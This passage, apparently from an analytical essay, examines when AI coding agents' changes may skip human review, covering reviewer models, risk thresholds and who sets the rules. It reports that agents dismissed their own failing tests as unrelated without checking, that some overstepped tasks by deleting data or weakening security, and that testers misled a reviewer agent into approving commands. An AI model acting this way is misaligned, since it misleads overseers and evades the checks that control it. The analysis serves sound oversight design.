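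A company could correct that overconfidence by calibrating the estimates, but the agents were also poor at telling good patches from bad ones. Given one successful patch and one failed patch, the GPT agent rated the successful one higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the other two agents did worse. Asking the agents to look for bugs, rather than whether the patch was correct, made their estimates more realistic. But for GPT, this lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally, so ordinary calibration would have worked better.

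Newer agents' own tests are not much more informative. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, develop 73 software features in stages. At each stage the agent extended its own earlier code, and hidden tests checked the result. The code passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour in 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages.

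After an agent failed a stage, it did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. When its own last test failed, it usually dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present (321 of 367 cases), and it checked that explanation in only 23 of those cases. The hidden tests seem to have been fair. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages where the agent's tests passed but the hidden tests failed. In 46, the first requirement the code broke was stated in the specifications or followed from them, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code.

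Agents are also poor at noticing that they need information. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several essential facts in each task and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague. On software tasks, four leading models of early 2026 resolved 24% to 36% of the gaps by asking. Given all the facts, they solved 67% to 85% of the tasks within three attempts, but this fell to 1% to 9% when they had to ask, partly because one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task.

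A clear way to ask for help makes agents more likely to stop when they run into an obvious obstacle. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave agents tasks that they couldn't finish without outside help, for example because the source files were read-only. Without a tool for handing the task to a person, 34.0% of runs continued until the budget ran out, compared with 6.7% with the tool. The tool may help less when an agent misunderstands a tax rule, because the agent gets no error message like the one a read-only folder produces.

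Agents do much better with explicit rules. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found that all ten models tested stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Yet when a written policy settled what to do, the three models tested on it were right at least 97% of the time. An agent can therefore probably follow "send any change to login code to a person", but a company shouldn't rely on "ask if you are unsure". An agent that asks for a review should get one, but the absence of a request is almost no evidence that the change is safe.

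### A second AI model

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a second agent applies rules about what Codex may do while it works. Codex works in a sandbox and must request approval for certain actions outside it, such as contacting a blocked website. In auto-review mode, the request goes to another Codex agent instead of the user. This reviewer sees the request and a shortened record of the session, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning.

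The reviewer approves or refuses an action and gives a reason. After a refusal, the first agent must find a safer method or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, interrupt the first agent's work. The user can overrule a refusal for one exact action, but the reviewer still checks the new attempt. Codex keeps transcripts of these reviews so people can examine the decisions.

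*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues for having a second agent review the first one's actions, because an agent trained to complete tasks may treat an approval step as an obstacle, while the reviewer's only job is to decide whether an action should go ahead. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The user had to answer three questions instead of 720.

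Even if the reviewer rarely interrupts, it can approve actions it should refuse. In tests with invented cases, it refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its task, such as by deleting data or weakening security, and let the rest through. Testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

Much of this design would work for finished changes. Most cases are decided by a fixed boundary and the rest by a separate model. The working agent can try again after a refusal, and a person steps in after repeated refusals. The success rates don't apply to finished changes, because a command that deletes a database looks dangerous by itself, while a wrong tax formula looks like any other edit. Codex can also write that formula without leaving the sandbox, so auto-review would never examine it.

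A model judging a finished change also needs to see more than the edited lines. A GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI let it open the whole codebase and run the program.

### Do two models share blind spots?

A second model adds less protection if it misses the same faults as the first. At OpenAI, one Codex model both writes code and reviews the company's pull requests, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025). *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that, among changes reviewed by an AI, Copilot reviewed 95.7% of those it had written, while Claude Code reviewed only 0.5% of its own.

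Using another company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and those from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models as judges of other models' answers, found about as much overlap between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Using a different type of judging system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two types of judge were wrong in the same places.

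*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether review by a second model catches more errors, using 30 pieces of AI-written work with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the work, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

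Song's counts also show that GPT-5.4 was more likely to miss an error if Claude had missed it. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors, but 69% of those Claude had missed. Some errors may simply be hard for any reviewer to find. The study is small, only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and Song excluded one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain.

Agreement among models can be misleading. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict success before any code existed, the models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

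Evidence from running the code seems to help more than extra opinions. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave six AI reviewers the results of the official tests for each patch. Five of them then caught more bad patches and rejected fewer good ones, and two made no mistakes on 122 new cases. Larger models weren't consistently better reviewers. Companies don't have official tests for a feature they have just invented, but acceptance tests from a domain expert are the closest substitute. A company that can afford either a third AI reviewer or a few more of those tests should probably choose the tests.

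### Models report, fixed code decides

Fixed code gives the same answer whenever anyone reruns it, but rules based on file locations are crude. Rewind's system and the plan in GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* therefore have models examine the code and ordinary software make the decision. ("MR" stands for merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request.)

At Rewind, each specialist AI reviewer reports its findings with a severity and a confidence score. A program that North calls the verdict engine then assigns a risk label and decides whether the AI's approval is enough without human review. The engine is a few hundred lines of tested code, so an engineer or auditor can trace why a change skipped human review. The AI reviews cost about $0.73 per change on average, though reviewing a large change can cost more than $12.

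The verdict engine distinguishes a change that needs fixing from one that needs human review. If the AI reviewers find a fault, they normally ask for a correction and check the change again. A person reviews the change only if it touches protected code, it is too large, or someone asks for a human review. This saves time, but a change that has failed several times is more likely to contain other faults. Rewind could copy Codex's limit and send a change to a person after its third failed AI review.

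GitLab plans to restrict the model further. In the first stage, described in GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment*, the model answers a fixed set of questions about the change and gives evidence for each answer. A separate formula, not the model, calculates the score, and each version of the formula has a number. If a risk level turns out to be wrong, engineers can see whether the model misread the code or the formula gave an answer too little weight.

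Sensitive subjects have a minimum risk level, which is "High" for database migrations and "Critical" for payments. The final level is the higher of this minimum and the formula's result, so a migration that the formula rates "Low" still gets a final level of "High".

GitLab also separates assessing a change's risk from deciding who reviews it. At first, people will only see the risk level, and nothing will depend on it, because GitLab thinks reviewers should learn whether to trust it before anyone automates decisions based on it. The separation also fits the finding by Kudum and colleagues that models' probability estimates shift when the prompt mentions costs. The design has no results yet. The first stage is unfinished, and the software stores the model's answers without turning them into a score.

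Neither design can correct for a fault or risk that the model fails to report. If the model wrongly answers that a change doesn't affect logins, the formula will produce the wrong level. Rules based on file locations are still a useful backstop.

Both systems can also miss risks added after the first assessment. GitLab assesses a change once, then shows how many edits have arrived since. This is harmless while nothing depends on the rating, but if it were used to route changes for review, an author could get a "Low" rating and then edit the login code. After a correction, Rewind's AI by default checks only whether the earlier problems are gone, so it can miss new ones the correction introduced. This check costs about a tenth as much as a full review. Fixed rules cost almost nothing to run, so a company should apply them to every new version, and repeat the full AI review when an edit does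 more than fix the reported problems.

### The code owner and the right to ask for a person

Code owners often know best what a change could break, but having them sort every change would use up the time the rule is meant to save. At two minutes each, sorting Rewind's 1,000 monthly changes would take 33 hours, about four times as long as fully reviewing 5% of them.

Owners can also be slow to respond, which GitLab's *MR Cycle Time Track* attributes to interruptions to other work, unfamiliar subject matter and time zone differences. When software assigns a change to a group of owners, each may expect someone else to review it. GitLab's *Intelligent Reviewer Assignment* proposes choosing one person instead.

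People can still correct the software without sorting every change themselves. Rewind's engineers, for example, have a command that sends a change to a person. Suppose the software estimates a feature's risk at 1%, but an engineer who knows about a recent outage would estimate 5%. If a bad change would cost $5,000 and reviewers catch half of them, the software's estimate implies that a $60 review would prevent an average loss of only $25. If the engineer is right, the review would prevent an average loss of $125, so it is worth requesting.

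These requests also show where the rule is wrong. If engineers keep asking for reviews of changes to one folder, the company should probably add that folder to the protected list. In its quarterly review, Rewind checks how often people use the command.

But whoever asks for a review is using someone else's time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a survey of 239 people with code review experience, many of them recruited through open-source projects. Of these, 78% said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. The researchers call the work that falls on a reviewer "reviewability debt" when a change looks finished but its purpose, testing or future owner is unclear. One respondent thought it unfair for a change to save its author ten minutes but take up an hour of the reviewer's time.

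If a reorganisation of the code passed the automated tests and supposedly left the program's behaviour unchanged, 52% of these reviewers would accept it from a person without further explanation, but only 20% would accept it from an AI. The true effect of AI authorship may be smaller than this gap suggests, because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation.

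When asked about newcomers who seemed to be submitting AI output carelessly, 56% of respondents said they would first ask the contributor to show that they understood the change. Only 13% said they would close changes that looked like unedited AI output. The researchers argue that stricter treatment is fair if contributors are told what is missing and how to get their change reviewed.

A company can apply the same principle to its own agents by sending back any change that lacks a clear purpose, relevant test results or a named person responsible for it. Reviewers can't rely on the description alone, because an agent can write a fluent description of code that nobody understands. The person who assigned the task should have to answer the reviewer's questions. That person would then do more of the extra work that a poorly prepared change creates.

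## Who should set the rule, and who may change it?

Somebody with authority has to choose the rule. This policy owner could be the engineering team, a central platform team (which runs the shared engineering tools), the owner of the service that would fail, the risk and compliance function, or a senior executive. They would probably choose different review thresholds for the same change, because they know different things and bear the consequences of different mistakes.

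### What each possible owner knows and pays for

| Policy owner | Knows most about | Knows least about | Pays for | Pressure to release quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering team | R, and how its code behaves | Harm outside its own product | Waiting, reviewing and some repairs | High |
| Central platform team | p and d across the company | L in each field | Complaints about its tools | Moderate, since managers often judge it on speed |
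| Owner of the service | L | p for changes from elsewhere | Outages, repairs and angry customers | Moderate to high |
| Risk and compliance | The legal part of L | p and R | Failed audits and fines, but few delays | Low |
| Senior executive | The total loss the company can stand | Individual systems | All of it, at a distance | High, and often its source |

At some companies, the engineering team is also the service owner. All Things Distributed's *A return to two-pizza culture* (2026) describes Amazon's version of this arrangement as "you build it, you own it". Engineers who must repair a failure themselves have a good reason to want a careful review.

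When an agent changes code, the people who get credit for the change may not be the people who deal with its failures. For example, if a central group runs an agent that deletes unused code throughout a company, that group gets credit for the cleanup, while the owners of each service deal with any outage it causes.

A central platform team can best measure p, because it sees far more changes. A product team that merges 40 changes a month would need about 31 months without a failure to show that its risk is below 0.24%. A platform team that sees 4,000 comparable changes a month could show the same thing in under two weeks. But it can't know how much harm a mistake would do in every field. According to engineering principles quoted in Mint's *Amazon tells its engineers to avoid the 'bleeding edge'*, the AI teams in Amazon's retail division "will not become domain experts in your area", and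 any team that joins a pilot has to contribute its own expertise and time.

Compliance staff are the most independent of release dates, though they may not notice the harm a slow review does. Executives can move reviewers between departments and decide how large a loss the company could survive, but they also set the delivery targets. At the company He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer wanted to double the number of merged changes per engineer. An executive with a goal like that could get closer to it just by raising the review threshold.

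### How the threshold depends on who pays

For the $5,000 feature, with a $60 review that catches half the bad changes, the company's review threshold is 2.4%. If the engineering team bears only $500 of the loss, because other departments handle the refunds and complaints, the team's threshold is 24%.

For a feature with a 10% risk, a $60 review would save the company $250 on average but save the team only $25. The team sensibly skips the review, which leaves the company $190 worse off. With 20 such features a month, the company loses $3,800 a month.

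A compliance officer can make the opposite mistake. If the officer would take the blame for the whole $5,000 loss but feels only $6 of the $60 cost of each review, the officer's threshold for requiring review is a 0.24% risk. The officer would then send a change with a 1% risk to a reviewer, spending $60 to avoid an average loss of $25.

| Who chooses | Review cost they bear | Loss they bear | Threshold they choose |
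|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody who counts all the company's costs | $60 | $5,000 | 2.4% |
| Engineering team | $60 | $500 | 24% |
| Compliance officer | $6 | $5,000 | 0.24% |

If the policy owner bears a share a of the review cost and a share b of the loss, the threshold they choose is (a/b) × R/(dL). Only the ratio of the two shares matters, so a team that bears a tenth of each will choose 2.4%, as the company would. A company can therefore correct the incentive by charging the team's budget for the same share of review time and losses, without making the team pay for everything it breaks.

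Charging teams for failures gives them a reason to hide some. If a team reports only half of its bad changes, a type of change with a true risk of 3% appears to have one of 1.5%, and the company stops reviewing it. Somebody outside the team should therefore count the failures.

Rewards for output also distort the threshold. If a manager's targets make a day's delay feel like an extra $40, the team in the example will act as if a review costs $100, which will raise its threshold from 24% to 40%. People do respond to such targets. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes reports that Amazon employees ran agents on pointless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard of AI use, which the company shut down in May.

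### When customers or the public bear the loss

A company can be in the same position as the engineering team. Suppose the faulty feature costs the company $5,000 and its customers another $45,000. The review threshold should be 0.24%, based on the full $50,000 loss, but a company that counts only its own loss will use 2.4%. At a 1% risk, a $60 review prevents an average loss of $25 for the company and $250 for the company and its customers combined.

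Refunds, contract penalties, lawsuits and lost business make a software company bear some of the harm its code causes. They work best when the customer notices the fault and can prove who caused it. A car-rental firm knows when its bookings have disappeared, but a patient whose doctor never saw an alert probably doesn't know there should have been one, and has no contract with the software company.

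The policy owner should include the whole harm in L, whoever bears it. A company that does so will pay for reviews that a less scrupulous competitor skips. That disadvantage is a good argument for outside rules that bind competitors equally, such as the payment-card industry's requirement to review software for security flaws.

### How four companies have arranged it

Each business unit at Meta can choose its own risk thresholds, according to Adams and colleagues. It can also decide whether its engineers may merge a change first and have it reviewed later, and which automated sources may skip review. One unit, called OrgA in the paper, has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so far that the risk score effectively no longer filters them, and it relies on the AI reviewer instead. A central team maintains stricter defaults for many of the other units.

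OrgA may have good reasons for its choice, since Meta first developed the risk score for that unit. But Adams and colleagues report reverts and incidents only for the whole programme, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether OrgA's choice led to more failures. Meta's units also share a large codebase. If one unit's change can break another's product, the first unit has the same incentive as the engineering team in the example to set its threshold too high.

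If agents' code gets worse, a percentile threshold also becomes looser without anyone editing it. A policy owner who sets one should therefore set a limit on the measured failure rate too.

Ona's engineering platform team runs the software that classifies changes, but Stark explains that the head of product design and engineering must approve any edit to the criteria, the evaluation logic or the AI reviewer's instructions, as well as any switch to another AI model. That person is presumably also responsible for delivery, so the approver is senior but not very independent. Ona has only about 40 people contributing code, and it may not have anyone more independent who understands the system well enough.

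Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance helped design the policy and track how well it worked. The company was also wise to set its stopping conditions before the trial, because people who have spent months on a project can usually find an excuse for a bad result. However, those conditions allowed a lot of damage.

Vercel would have stopped the trial if rollbacks had reached 7.2 a week, up from 2.8 before the change. Just below that limit, it would have had about 4.4 extra rollbacks a week. If 58% of its 400 weekly changes skip a $60 review, it saves about $13,900 a week, so the trial could have continued at a loss if each extra rollback cost more than about $3,200. Rollbacks actually fell to 1.9 a week. A company that copies this method should first work out how much loss its stopping limits would permit.

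Stopping if engineers turned against the policy would have protected them from an annoying system, but not necessarily from an unsafe one, which engineers tired of waiting for approval may well like.

North, who describes the policy, leads the technical operations group at Rewind and so probably has to deal with some of the failures. North's criteria for expanding the system are its rate of agreement with human reviewers and the numbers of incidents and reverts. These criteria are meant to keep anyone from advancing the project out of enthusiasm, and the rollout stops if the results no longer meet them.

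Rewind's 90-day limit on suppressing a type of AI finding is a useful safeguard against gradual loosening. Without the limit, engineers who dismissed several noisy warnings in one bad week could permanently silence warnings about a real problem.

### Amazon's disputed approval rule

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. One kept shoppers from checking out, viewing prices or opening their accounts for six hours. The Financial Times then reported a rule requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by less senior engineers, and The Decoder and others repeated the report. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the website's infrastructure, sent the leaked email on which the report was based.

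Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. None of the incidents, it says, involved AI-written code. The company also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

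Leaked documents complicate that denial. Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

Other leaks describe a different restriction. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, citing Business Insider, quotes Treadwell on temporary measures that would add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 systems whose failure can directly affect customers. Engineers would have to document changes more fully and get more approvals, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* (2026).

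Amazon's denial and this second set of reports could both be accurate, because a company can require more approvals for its checkout system without adding any requirement for people who use AI. The senior-approval rule may have been a proposal that Amazon dropped, or the first reports may have misdescribed it. The episode is poor evidence about whether such a rule works, because Amazon denies ever having had it.

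A rule that depends on the tool would require a senior engineer to approve a corrected typo on an internal page if AI helped with it, but not a handwritten edit to the checkout code. A rule that depends on the system follows L much more closely. The tool-based rule would also take a lot of time from senior engineers, though not from the executive who made it. If each senior engineer had four junior colleagues who each submitted ten AI-assisted changes a week, approving them at 15 minutes each would take ten hours a week.

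An executive can tighten the rules for 335 systems at once, which no service owner could do. But executives tend to act just after an outage, when the damage is fresh in everybody's mind and they are likely to overreact. A 90-day limit reduces the harm if they do.

Amazon's later memo covers how engineers work and how managers should judge them. The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* (2026) reports that the memo circulated inside the company in September and went on its website on 27 October. In the memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) says that long-term outcomes are the best measure of engineers. Terkowitz calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures that could do harm as targets, but still considers them useful because they have tended to rise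 along with better results.

How a team is judged matters for the review threshold because skipping reviews raises the number of merged changes, whether or not the changes are sound. A team judged on long-term outcomes must also account for failures. But some failures take years to appear, and by then the person who relaxed the rule may have a different job.

### Outside boards that approve each change

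Long before they had coding agents, many companies set up change approval boards to judge changes independently. A board is made up of managers and specialists from outside the team making the change. They must approve the change before it goes live, and they have less reason to hurry than the team does.

Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) surveyed technology workers for their book *Accelerate*. They found that organisations requiring approval from an outside board or manager released software less often and took longer to deliver changes and recover from failures, but had no lower rate of failed changes. The 2019 *State of DevOps* report, from the same research programme, also found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures.

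Surveys can't prove that the boards caused the delays, because an organisation may set up a board when its systems are old and fragile, and such systems are slow to change anyway. Still, the cost formula gives a plausible reason for the result. If the board meets weekly, the average change waits three and a half days, and if each day's delay costs $100, R is at least $350. If reviewers who barely know the code catch one bad change in twenty, reviewing a $5,000 feature avoids at most $250 in losses, even if the feature is certain to be bad.

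Britain's Financial Conduct Authority raised a similar doubt in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), its review of how financial firms change their systems. The firms' boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they examined, and some boards rejected none in 2019. Teams may submit only changes that are ready, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is careless. But a board that never rejects a change prevents failures only if its questions lead teams to improve their changes.

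These findings are evidence against having outsiders judge each change. They have little bearing on whether outsiders should set the rule, because setting it requires no familiarity with the edited lines and doesn't delay any changes. They also don't support skipping human review, since *Accelerate* recommends review by colleagues in place of the board.

### Error budgets

*Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes a way Google developed to settle the argument between engineers who want to release new features and those who have to keep the service running. Product managers set a target for reliability, and the gap between that target and 100% is the error budget. If a service should work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A monitoring system that neither side controls measures the failures. While some of the budget remains,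 the team may keep releasing changes.

Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) includes a sample policy under which a team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes if its service has exceeded its error budget (the amount of failure its reliability target allows) over the previous four weeks. Releases resume once the service is back within its target. The chief technology officer settles any disagreement about the calculation or the response.

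A company could set a monthly limit on bad changes merged without human review. Suppose a service merges 200 unreviewed changes a month, each with a 1% risk of a $5,000 loss. It should expect an average of two bad changes and $10,000 in losses a month. The policy owner might allow three bad changes and, after a fourth, require human review of every change for the rest of the month. The engineering team would then bear more of the consequences of a loose threshold, because it would lose its quick approvals if it let too many faults through.

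The limit needs some slack. Even if the risk stays at 1%, chance alone will produce four or more bad changes in about one month in seven. A tighter limit would trigger reviews more often when the risk had not risen.

Error budgets also work only for failures that are fairly common and easy to notice. Tax software can run 100% of the time while giving wrong answers. If a change has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a company's backups, the budget won't reflect that risk until the backups are gone, so such changes need a fixed rule.

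### Dividing the decision

No single candidate has both the necessary knowledge and the right incentives, so a company can give each part of the decision to the people best placed to make it:

- **Service owners** state L, with help from domain experts.
- **A central team** measures p and d, using random audits as well as incident records, and works out R.
- **The compliance function** sets minimums, such as the types of change that always need a person.
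- **A named executive** approves the resulting threshold and accepts the risk that remains.

For example, the owner of a shop's refund service estimates that a bad change would cost $20,000, including the harm to customers. The central team finds that one kind of agent-written change to the service is bad 0.4% of the time and that reviewers catch half of the bad ones. A review costs $60, so it is worth its cost only if more than 0.6% of changes are bad. These changes fall below that threshold and may skip review. The compliance team still requires a person to review any change to who can authorise a refund.

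The executive then considers the yearly total. If agents make 1,000 of these changes a year, the company should expect four bad ones, costing $80,000. Reviewing them all would cost $60,000 and prevent $40,000 of that loss, so skipping the reviews is cheaper. But the executive must be willing to lose $80,000 a year. If the number of changes triples, the expected loss rises to $240,000 even though nobody has changed the rule, so the approval should include a limit on volume.

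Giving each service a fixed number of review hours would discourage its owner from exaggerating L. The central team may want its software to approve as many changes as possible, so people outside the team should do some of the audits.

The company also has to decide who may change the rule later, and tightening it should be easier than loosening it. An engineer who sees a problem should be able to stop auto-approval for a service immediately, but only the executive should be able to raise the threshold. Replacing the AI model, rewriting its instructions or retraining the risk score should count as changing the rule. Ona treats replacing the model this way.

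If tightening the rules is always easier than loosening them, though, they will grow stricter after every incident until people are reviewing nearly everything again. Emergency restrictions should therefore expire unless somebody renews them, as Amazon's reported 90-day measures would. Exemptions from review should expire too, as Rewind's suppressions do.

### Is anybody answerable?

The main objection to dividing the decision is that nobody is then responsible for the result. After a serious failure, the service owner can blame the estimate of p, the central team can blame the estimate of L, the compliance function can point out that the change met every minimum, and the executive can say that the figures came from other people.

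Written estimates make this harder, because people can compare them with what happened. In the refund example, the company expected four bad changes a year at $20,000 each. If there are 12, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the central team has to explain its estimate or show what changed. If there are four but they cost $60,000 each, the service owner's figure was probably too low. If a law required human review of these changes, the compliance function set the wrong minimum. If there are four at $20,000 each, the estimates were right, and the executive had agreed to that loss in advance.

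This works less well for rare disasters. A single $5 million failure could come from a bad estimate or very bad luck, and the company may never find out which. The executive, who could have asked for a stricter rule, should still answer for it. The executive therefore needs real authority over the threshold and the reviewers' time, and few enough of these approvals to read each one properly, or signing them will add no protection.

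Giving one team control of the whole rule would make it clearer whom to blame but wouldn't improve the rule. The engineering team that bears $500 of a $5,000 loss would still choose 24%. A small company may have to combine several of these roles in one person. Even then, the person responsible for delivery dates should not be the only one counting failures.
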